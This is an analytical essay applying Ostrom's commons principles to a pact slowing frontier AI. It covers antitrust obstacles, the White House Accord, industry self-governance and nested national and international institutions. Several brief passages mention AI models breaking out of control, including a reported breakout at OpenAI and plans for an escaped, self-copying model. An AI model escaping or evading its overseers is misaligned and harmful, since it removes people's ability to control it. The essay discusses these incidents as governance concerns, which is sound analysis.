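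A pact to limit AI development would produce many disputes that need to be settled quickly. Companies could disagree about whether two training runs count as one, how to adjust a perplexity figure for different ways of splitting text, or whether a failed test came from a dangerous model or a badly written question. Letting a company keep training during a dispute would give it a reason to prolong the dispute, but making it stop would give rivals a reason to make false accusations. A ruling within a week would limit both problems.

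Valencia's choice of judges would not work as well for AI. There are only a handful of leading companies, so any judge from a rival would benefit if the accused had to stop training. For this reason, King and Lenox argue that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", who understand the evidence but can't use a penalty to gain an advantage over a competitor. They would be hard to find, because many people who know enough about frontier models work for one of the companies or may want to.

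A public hearing could also reveal the kind of information that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. The judges could hear the evidence in private and publish the ruling with a short explanation, but the public would then have to trust the judges more than Valencia's onlookers need to trust the syndics.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport is a closer model for the speed of rulings and the choice of judges. It sends a panel of independent arbitrators to each Olympic Games, and they aim to rule within 24 hours, before the athlete's event takes place. Athletes accept the panel's authority when they sign the entry form. AI companies don't have to sign a similar agreement to train a model, so either they would have to agree to such a court among themselves or governments would have to make accepting it a condition of getting something they need, such as chips.

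## Who makes the rules, and the right to organise

Ostrom's third principle is that most people who live under a rule can help change it, and her seventh is that governments don't challenge the users' right to make their own rules. In Törbel the two principles supported each other, because the cattle owners' yearly meeting would have had little to decide if the canton had written every rule. In AI they conflict, because the more freedom a government gives companies to write their own rules, the less say everyone else has over a danger they also face.

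### Why villagers obey rules they helped to make

People who help write a rule know what it requires and have heard their neighbours promise to keep it. Those promises matter because most of the users Ostrom studied kept a rule only as long as others did. In her laboratory game, groups that had voted for their own fines broke 4 per cent of their agreements.

Voting also tends to produce a reasonable rule, since a bad one would hurt the voters. Suppose the ten herders from the earlier example vote on whether each may add a cow. If all ten do, each gains 100 and bears 150 of damage, so they vote no. Now suppose the cows foul a stream and nine-tenths of the damage falls on a village downstream. Each herder gains 100 and loses only 15, so all ten vote yes. Everyone who must obey the rule had a vote and will probably obey it, but the village loses 1,350.

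AI companies are in much the same position as the upstream herders. A handful of them build frontier models, and almost everyone alive is exposed to what those models might do. Under Stern's version of the third principle, the whole range of people with an interest in the outcome should therefore take part. There are too many of them to meet, so most would have to rely on legislatures, public consultations or campaigns. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one such campaign, Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

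The developers still have to take part, because they know the models best and will have to carry out the rules. A village meeting wins the users' consent and protects the people at risk, since they are the same people. AI chief executives can meet and consent on behalf of their companies, but the people most at risk don't take part.

### Who has written the rules so far

None of the main joint efforts on frontier AI gave the public a vote, and none is legally binding.

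| Effort | Who took part | Who was absent | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, from 2023 | Leading American developers | Chinese developers, the public | Some cooperation on safety, with no limit on development |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, including China's Zhipu | Many other developers, the public | Safety plans that each company writes for itself |
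| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | Most people outside the industry | Nothing; it asks the US government for help |
| Calls for a slowdown, September 2026 | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind | Meta, Chinese developers, the public | Nothing jointly |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies and the White House | Microsoft, Amazon, foreign developers, the public | Internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary |

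The Frontier Model Forum is the companies' closest equivalent to a canal association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Just Security also lists Amazon and Meta as members. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In Ostrom's terms this is provision, like clearing silt from a shared canal. The forum has not attempted the harder job of deciding how much each member may take, which here would mean deciding how fast each may develop AI.

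The Seoul commitments went further on paper. The companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their plans before a summit in Paris in February 2025, but METR counted only 12 published plans that March. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its promises, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

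Anthropic's policy shows how such promises can weaken. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to stop training a model if it couldn't ensure adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that stopping alone made little sense while competitors carried on. The villagers Ostrom studied would have recognised this reasoning, but Anthropic had made its promise without first getting the same promise from its rivals.

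The July letter came from employees of the companies. They included senior executives and asked Washington to help build the tools to slow AI development if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder notes that the letter doesn't call for a pause and that the signatories disagree among themselves. Amodei signed, as did Leo Gao of OpenAI. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Gao compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Employees have some power that the public lacks, because a company can't easily train a model without them. But they depend on the company for their pay, and many own its shares.

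In September the company heads did little more than agree in public. Amodei published his essay on the 12th, and the other three responded the same day. Rosenbacke and colleagues record that Musk wrote "Dario is right", while Hassabis supported the direction but said the details still needed work. Anthropic and OpenAI made the firmest promise, which was to give outside evaluators access. Two days later Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct and gave the public six weeks to comment. This gave the public more say than any of the efforts in the table, although Microsoft may ignore the comments and the code covers only Microsoft's models.

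The White House Accord has the firmest dates. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), with further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the framework legal force. Until that happens, a company that misses the December deadline will mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. Regulators could perhaps accuse a company of deceiving customers if it falsely claimed to follow the Accord, but that would punish the false claim without forcing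 the company to hire an auditor.

The Accord's signatories include Nvidia, which sells chips to the others and so profits when they build faster, but nobody signed for the people who would bear most of a disaster. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported smaller developers' objections in August to federal AI rules that Washington had not made public. This secrecy makes it hard for those developers to help improve the rules.

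Europe has come closer to Stern's standard. Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, academics and civil-society groups. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The drafters held separate workshops with the model developers, so the developers probably had more influence than most contributors. Meta still refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

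OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) argued that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, company or special interest group, should decide the pace of AI. Under its plan, a federal centre would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, which would give the public more information. But the centre could not block a release, so the developer would still make the decision. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

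### When slowing down together is illegal

Even if the developers agreed to slow down, American law might forbid them to keep the agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see a joint pause that way, since rivals would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

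The size of the risk depends on the design. Felstead considers a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models.

| Version of the scheme | What the companies promise | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing; each decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
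| Shared auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Higher, because one company's failed test still halts another's work |
| Formal agreement | All promise one another to pause | Highest |

The most dependable kind of pause is also the riskiest legally, because the commitment, verification and penalties for cheating that help it hold are good evidence of an agreement between competitors. A pact built on Ostrom's principles would include all three, giving a prosecutor most of the evidence for an antitrust case.

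Arguing that an agreement improves safety may not protect it under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient if the agreement addressed catastrophic risks that fall mostly on people outside it, but a company's lawyers have to consider what the company could lose by testing that in court.

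That cost could be large because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had reduced the value of each of 50 million subscriptions by $2 a month for a year. The loss would be $1.2 billion and the award $3.6 billion.

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California. They argue that the four companies agreed to slow down and so reduced what subscribers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. They will have difficulty proving an agreement, since four executives can publicly favour the same idea without having made a deal.

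Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. They may have had different activities in mind, since comparing test methods or reporting an incident carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a pace. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Just Security is less optimistic, noting that the agencies' general guidelines on collaboration no longer exist and that official advice on a specific plan often takes months.

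Congress has a more direct remedy in front of it. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, which the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) presented mainly as a defence against foreign rivals copying American models. The text goes much further. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would also exempt agreements to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, on several conditions:

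- Before the slowdown starts, the companies must tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they are addressing and what they will restrict.
- Reducing that risk must be the agreement's "exclusive purpose", with no more than an insubstantial part of it serving any other.
- If someone sues, the companies must prove that they meet the test.
- The attorney general can ask a court to stop the agreement if it is likely to increase the overall risk.

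The second condition could be hard to meet. A pause that protects the public may also save each company billions of dollars, and a plaintiff would argue that saving money was part of the purpose. The bill also doesn't specify whether members could penalise a company that cheats. If they jointly cut it off from chips or shared research, it could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

In the autumn, the bill looked unlikely to pass. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, but by September Trump had rejected calls for regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law.

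Competition lawyers are wary of an exemption too. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether rivals who coordinate a slowdown need special protection. The most common answer was that they need no exemption but would benefit from official guidance. One expert preferred direct government regulation of AI, which is close to what Felstead considers the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy. Such a law would also give the public a say through its representatives, which a waiver for private talks would not.

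An American exemption would not apply in the European Union, which has its own competition law. Judging by the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU antitrust chief's view is close to the opposite of the companies' case for slowing down together.

### A company's own limits and the Pentagon

Governments can also undermine the right to organise by punishing users for the limits they set. In the nearest AI example, Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage.

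In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The decisions don't strictly contradict each other, because the designations rest on different laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

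The Pentagon has a serious argument that an elected government should decide how a country defends itself, and that a private company that reserves a veto over military uses takes part of that decision away from the voters. On this view, the participation principle counts against Anthropic. But the Pentagon could have protected its authority by buying from someone else. A supply-chain designation goes further because Anthropic can also lose work with the department's other contractors, so the next developer will learn that it may lose much more than one sale if it sets a limit.

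The case is an imperfect test of Ostrom's principle, since Anthropic was setting terms as a seller rather than making rules with other users of a shared resource. The majority's reasoning could still matter for a pact, because companies that promise to withdraw or alter a dangerous model must keep the ability to do so. If courts treat that ability as a security risk, a company that supplies the military may have to choose between the pact and its contract.

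### When self-made rules become a cartel

The officials who oppose an exemption have a good economic reason to worry. Suppose two companies each spend $40 billion a year on new models, mostly to avoid falling behind the other. If they agree to halve this, each saves $20 billion and loses few customers to its rival, while everyone waits longer for better products. They would want that deal even if AI were perfectly safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, joint restraint slows the growth of profits, so the net effect depends on how much of the spending is defensive.

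Regulation can then keep newcomers out. If audits and safety reports cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 20 per cent for one with $100 million. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, made this point three days after Amodei's essay. He said that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration also criticised the request, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

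David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the law that Amodei proposed in November "regulatory capture". Capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to shut out competitors. Such laws can spare small companies, which is the usual answer to this charge. California and New York, for example, reserve their heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. This helps start-ups, but they become subject to the heavier duties just as they grow big enough to threaten the leading companies.

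Amodei's proposal would let the government block risky training runs, including Anthropic's own. An incumbent that only wanted protection would have little reason to offer that. Trump has asked why the companies want regulation that, "if strongly implemented", would drive them into bankruptcy. Ferguson and Trump can't both be right about the same rules. Strict limits on the most capable models would hurt the leading companies most, whereas a law that mainly required paperwork would fit Sacks's description.

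The rule-makers' self-interest doesn't settle the question either. Törbel's established cattle owners kept newcomers off the pasture for their own benefit, and the pasture survived because of that exclusion. The arrangement was fairly harmless because they sold too little cheese to set its price. The leading AI companies have power over their market, so the public has more reason to watch what they agree among themselves.

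Banking offers a precedent for private rules that later became public ones. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks policed one another through a clearing house, which inspected members rumoured to be in trouble, published its findings and could suspend or expel a member. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this example to argue that supervision can begin as a contract and become law later. But the clearing house mainly protected its own members, and in the panic of 1907 the worst runs hit trust companies, most of which were outside it. Congress created the Federal Reserve six years later.

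The Senate bill could guard better against a cartel. It would keep the companies' notice to the Justice Department secret, even from freedom-of-information requests, so customers, smaller rivals and the wider public would have no chance to object before a slowdown began. Congress could require the department to publish each notice with the dangerous technical details removed and invite comments. It could also make the exemption lapse after a few months unless the companies showed that the risk remained. Companies could still start a slowdown themselves, but they would have to explain it to the people it affects.

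## Nested institutions, from company to world

Even if American companies started a slowdown and explained it in public, they would still need a government to back it and foreign developers to join it. Ostrom's eighth principle, nested institutions, is about how governing bodies at different levels can support one another in this way.

Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999) describes how farmers run many large irrigation systems. Farmers on the same field channel share its water and maintain the channel. They may send a representative to an organisation for the whole branch canal, which may send one to a central committee. That committee looks after the headworks, where the water leaves the river. The rules may be quite different from one branch to the next.

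Chhattis Mauja, a large irrigation system in Nepal, uses a single unit to link its layers. In the 1950s each branch had to send one worker to the main canal for every 17 hectares it irrigated. The farmers later used the same unit to divide the water and the votes. A branch with 5 of the 177 units gets 5/177 of the water (about 3 per cent) and supplies the same share of the labour and votes. A branch that wants more water therefore has to supply more labour.

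### Layers, centres and chains of command

Nesting is one form of polycentric governance, though people often use "nested" and "polycentric" as if they meant the same thing.

| Arrangement | Who makes the rules | Who settles a clash between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Single hierarchy | The top office, and lower ones carry out its orders | The top office |
| Nested institutions | Each layer, within limits set by the layers above | The layer above both groups |
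| Polycentric governance | Several partly independent centres, which may overlap | A court, a higher layer or the centres themselves by bargaining |
| Fragmentation | Many bodies with no rules in common | Nobody |

Institutions are nested rather than fragmented when a shared framework covers everyone. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, 2023) describes tiers whose decision-makers coordinate within "a shared overarching system of rules".

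Suppose California requires an AI company to publish a safety report and the US government orders the company to keep it secret. An American court can decide which order prevails. But if the European Commission demands a model's source code and the US government forbids its export, no court has authority over both. AI governance is therefore partly nested within the United States and within the European Union, but fragmented between them.

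### What the layers do for one another

A higher layer of authority can make local penalties effective. At Mawelle, the police instead undermined local enforcement by protecting the newcomers whom the other fishers were trying to shut out. A company that expelled a cheat from an AI pact would need to know that a regulator or court would not reverse the decision.

Higher layers also deal with harm that one group does to another. Suppose two branch canals are each entitled to half of a river's water, and one takes 70 per cent. Its farmers may share that water fairly and break none of their branch's rules while the other branch's crops die, so better government within the first branch won't help. Only a body above both branches can make it take less. Stern wanted higher authorities to do the same for global risks.

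Lower layers supply knowledge that the centre lacks. In Nepal's Chitwan valley, engineers for the Asian Development Bank recommended a very large loan for an irrigation dam. They had not noticed 85 irrigation systems that farmers there already ran, most of which produced three irrigated crops a year.

### Whether the local logic holds for the world

Michael McGinnis and Elinor Ostrom argued in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* that research on villages is relevant to international cooperation because many of the problems are alike, the underlying logic is the same at both scales, and a global regime that undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last.

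The argument about logic is correct but proves less than it seems to. Two herders and two superpowers can face the same prisoner's dilemma, but the herders also have a village meeting, a shared court and families that will intermarry. The point about local cooperation is more useful, because a treaty that replaced California's and the EU's safety laws with vague promises could leave the world less protected.

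The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging example from real treaties. *Governing the invisible commons* (Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) compares it with the period before it took effect in 1989. Scientists had worked out in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up and destroy ozone. The treaty began with 21 countries and included every country by 2009. CFC production fell rapidly, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover towards the end of this century.

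Ostrom's theory would not have predicted an easy success. The gases are invisible, spread everywhere and can stay in the air for centuries, so most of the negotiators would not live to see the benefit. There were many countries, and they wanted different things. The main producers were few and had similar interests, which should have helped them organise against the treaty.

Several things overcame these obstacles. DuPont, a leading CFC producer, had developed substitutes and came to favour strict rules because it expected to dominate the market for them. Poorer countries got more time to comply and a fund to help pay for the change. The fund's executive committee had seven members each from developed and developing countries. A secretariat collected figures on each country's emissions.

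Negotiators also had a common measure, ozone-depletion potential, which compares the damage done by a tonne of each chemical. Replacing 100 tonnes of one gas with 100 tonnes of another that is a tenth as harmful counts as a 90 per cent cut. The nearest equivalent in AI law is training compute, but it is a poorer guide to danger because better algorithms let developers build a more capable model without using more compute.

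Frontier AI, like the CFC industry, has few producers. But it has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes, since nobody sells a much safer kind of model that does the same work and earns more. A company that did would have a selfish reason to lobby for strict limits on everyone else.

Epstein and colleagues doubt that graduated sanctions matter much between countries, because members of the Montreal Protocol complied even though nobody ever used its sanctions. This is weak evidence, since sanctions can deter violations without being used. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the Protocol's success to its restrictions on trade with non-members.

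### Five large systems

In *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014) compared the Montreal Protocol with four other cases. Two of the four had partly improved. Pollution in the Rhine fell after the countries along it agreed on a plan in the 1980s, and fish stocks on Australia's Great Barrier Reef grew after the government raised the share of the marine park closed to fishing from 4 to 34 per cent. The other two, Indonesia's forests and the Atlantic bluefin tuna fishery, were mostly failures.

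| Principle | What the five cases showed |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Moderate support in all five, for both membership and the resource |
| Rules fit local conditions | Support in four |
| Fair return on contributions | Support in three |
| Users help change the rules | Mixed; the Rhine and the Reef improved without it |
| Monitoring | Strong support for watching the resource, weaker for watching users |
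| Monitors answer to users | No clear support in any |
| Graduated sanctions | No clear effect in any |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | No direct evidence; courts and negotiations may have done the job |
| Right to organise recognised | Support only on the Rhine |
| Nested institutions | Mixed; the Rhine supports it, but the tuna fishery was nested too |

In its conclusion, the paper reports strong support for graduated sanctions and dispute settlement, in four cases out of five, but its discussion of the cases finds no clear evidence for either. The table above follows the discussion. Fleischman and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the tuna fishery had nested institutions. They see little effect of nesting in the Montreal Protocol, whereas Epstein and colleagues thought it had helped. Epstein worked on both papers, so even people who know a case well can disagree about what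 counts as nesting.

The result on monitors is the most surprising, because accountable monitors were the best-supported feature in Cox and colleagues' small commons. In the large systems, monitors were mostly government agencies only distantly accountable to users, yet several did well. Fleischman and colleagues suggest that voters, campaign groups and industry bodies may have taken the users' place. On the Rhine, for example, farmers' associations, environmental groups and waterworks all kept watch.

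That is good news for outside evaluators of AI companies, who will never answer to users the way a canal guard does. The three better cases did share strong monitoring of the resource itself. For AI, the comparable task would be measuring how close the world is to disaster, which researchers can't yet do.

In the tuna fishery, countries negotiated quotas on behalf of their own fleets, lobbied to raise those quotas, and routinely ignored or manipulated the scientific advice. The US and Chinese governments could do the same for their AI companies. Adding a layer of national governments helps only if their interests differ from the companies' interests.

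Fleischman and colleagues acknowledge that their five cases are not a strong test, and they treat their findings as hypotheses. They chose the cases partly because they knew them and the literature was available. But the weak support they found for nesting agrees with Cox's larger review. Layers seem to help when they do particular jobs, so having several layers is not in itself a reason for confidence.

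### How nuclear rivals came to inspect one another

The closest industrial precedent is the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended a new safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and the power companies created INPO that year. Every American company with a nuclear plant is now a member.

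INPO sends experienced plant operators to inspect other companies' plants. In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". E&E News adds that the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, but the government also tightened its own rules after that accident, so INPO can't take all the credit.

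Companies accept this partly because of how American law divides the cost of an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys as much private insurance as it can from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator must help pay the rest, as Reddy explains in a blog post on AI insurance.

Suppose 50 operators split $10 billion in accident costs equally, so that each would owe $200 million for an accident at another operator's plant. If inspections cut the yearly chance of that accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, each operator would save an average of $2 million a year and would be willing to pay up to that amount to have its rivals inspected. The nuclear blogger Devanney calls the law a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. So although membership is voluntary, an operator that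 wants to run a plant has little choice but to join.

| What supports INPO | Does frontier AI have it? |
|---|---|
| Every operator belongs | No; the Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members |
| Each operator pays for the others' accidents | No |
| Insurers expect members to pass inspections | No |
| A regulator can shut a plant | In part; the EU can remove a model from its market, and Washington has used export controls |
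| Members compete little, so inspectors can share what they learn | No; a rival's inspector could carry off research secrets |
| A frightening accident that everyone remembers | Only partly; the 2026 breakouts alarmed experts but did limited damage |

Governments could provide some of these supports. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes making frontier developers liable, up to a limit, for catastrophic or nearly catastrophic events whether or not they were careless, and requiring them to insure against this liability. Insurers would then have a reason to check safety practices before offering cover. A shared pool like the nuclear industry's would also give OpenAI a financial stake in Anthropic's safety, and vice versa.

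If five developers each had to pay up to $10 billion, however, the pool would cover only 5 per cent of a $1 trillion disaster. Insurers would also struggle to price an event that has never happened. Liability should therefore work better against serious accidents than against the worst ones, where no company would survive to pay.

After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a White House commission considered an offshore oil equivalent of INPO, the nuclear industry's peer-review body. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the new body would supplement strong federal regulation. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford paper, draws lessons from nuclear power and aviation for AI consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, and also makes recommendations to national regulators. The nuclear model combines peer review with regulation, so an AI company that offers peer review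 as a substitute for regulation is adopting only half of that model.

### AI's layers as they stand

AI already has institutions at every level from the company to the United Nations, but they support one another less than the tiers of an irrigation system do.

| Layer | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | Hold back a model that fails the company's own tests | A plan for a rival's failure, and anyone to enforce the policy |
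| US states | Fine developers that break reporting rules | Secure support from the federal government |
| US federal government | Use export controls and contracts, and collect voluntary promises | A law setting out frontier developers' safety duties |
| European Union | Demand documents, levy fines and restrict models in its market | Power over training elsewhere |
| National AI institutes | Test models and compare methods | In most cases, a right to demand access |
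| UN scientific panel | Study incidents and warn governments | Power over companies or countries |
| United States and China | Talk to each other | An agreement that either side can check |

At the lowest level of governance, each company's policy sets out what it will do when its own model becomes dangerous. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies are isolated from one another and say little about what other companies, cloud providers or governments should do if prevention fails. In a crisis, these groups would have to discuss how to respond together for the first time.

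Mengesha also notes a clause that can make one failure spread. Anthropic has proposed that a developer may lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold without them. The villagers Ostrom studied made equally conditional promises, but a guard fined anyone who cheated, so the others could keep following the rule. Without a layer above the companies to penalize breaches, one company's breach allows the others to lower their safeguards.

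Mengesha's remedy is a registry kept by a public authority. Companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file what they would do in a given emergency, and the authority would look for gaps. It might find that a developer's plan for an escaped model depends on a cloud provider cutting off its servers, while the provider plans to wait for a government order that no official has authority to give. Participants could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. This would be a modest form of nesting, since the authority would not have to tell anyone what the right response is.

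The middle layers hinder as well as help each other. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, while President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating it. If he succeeded and no federal law replaced theirs, he would remove the state layer without adding a national one.

National institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute have the expertise to test models, but Chatham House shows how small they are beside the industry. Britain initially committed £100 million to its institute over two years. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the institute's two-year commitment roughly every two hours. An international network of these institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, not including China.

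The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no such power over access, but it can speak to countries that would distrust an American or Chinese institute. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it published its first brief, on the breakout at OpenAI, in September 2026. The panel warned that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people could control more capable systems. A shared account of the facts was important for the ozone treaty, and the international layer is best placed to provide one for AI.

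Governance is weakest at the global level. Chatham House argues that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. It expects a durable system to emerge, if at all, only after a crisis. Its view that Washington wants no regulation is now out of date, since the government has forced Anthropic to withdraw models and obtained the White House Accord. But these American measures cover American companies and do nothing to bring China in. Even Amodei, who wants a slowdown, calls the higher forms of global agreement unlikely.

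### Many centres or one

Ostrom gave an argument for having several authorities. Suppose any new fishing policy has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If one agency governs a whole coast, the chance that the policy fails along the whole coast is 1 in 10. If three independent authorities each govern a third of it, that chance falls to 1 in 1,000. The authorities can also learn from each other's failures and copy what worked.

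Ostrom added the essential condition that the fisheries be fairly separate. With three authorities, the chance that at least one fails is 27 per cent, nearly three times the risk with one. On a coast this higher risk is worth taking, because a bad policy in the north doesn't harm the southern fish. But if a single failure could ruin everyone, three authorities would be far worse than one.

| | One authority | Three independent authorities |
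|---|---|---|
| Chance that everyone suffers, if failures stay local | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that everyone suffers, if any failure spreads | 10% | 27% |

Some AI harms stay local and others cross borders. A poor rule about chatbots in schools mostly hurts the place that adopted it, so countries can safely try different ones, but a poor rule about containing a model that could copy itself across the internet can hurt everybody. It is therefore sensible to leave most AI rules to many separate authorities and seek a common minimum standard for the few dangers that cross every border.

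The authorities also have to be independent of one another, and AI's lawmakers are not. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and both rely on the same compute threshold. If a dangerous model falls below that threshold, both states will miss it.

Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, is more hopeful about governance with many centres. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the UN, NATO and the African Union. They expected to find division, but the bodies largely agreed on what AI governance should achieve, such as accountability and data protection, while differing on methods. Turobov thinks such a system is resilient because it doesn't depend on any single body. That may be true of the subjects in these documents, but it is hardly reassuring about the race to build the most capable models, where it is easy to agree on aims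 and hard to settle who will stop first.

Rosenbacke and colleagues start with steps each centre could take without waiting for the others. A developer could publish who has the power to stop a training run, how long each model took to build, and how long outsiders took to check it. A hospital could refuse to buy from a developer that won't publish this. A pension fund could ask the same questions before investing, and a legislature could attach them to a defence budget. Contracts that let an outsider stop a company would come later, followed by laws.

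They support this with fifty older safeguards, from the football referee to the product recall, and find that almost all began as one rule at one point, adopted by one party. The idea is attractive, and a company loses little by being the first to publish. But they chose safeguards that people still remember, and nobody has counted the single rules that never grew or spread, or that a competitor's success wiped out. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

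The proposal acknowledges that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a company that would lose years of work by stopping could withdraw or move abroad. It also acknowledges that once a developer has released a model's weights, there may be no company in which to place a supervisor. The binding stops would therefore take effect only when a set number of developers had signed, as many treaties do, and law would eventually replace the contracts.

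In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international regimes to weigh the case for a central body. A single organisation could have more political weight and avoid duplicated work, and a well-designed one could stop countries from shopping around for the easiest forum. It could also be slow and brittle, and the stricter its rules, the fewer countries would join. They concluded that a good central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. For the time being, they advised watching whether the scattered institutions organised themselves.

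Six years later, institutions inside the United States and Europe have begun to fit together, but this has not happened across the Pacific. Some later proposals are much more centralised. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, with its member countries banning everyone else from doing so. This would end the race if it worked, but it would also put the most powerful technology under one organisation's control, with no rival to catch its mistakes.

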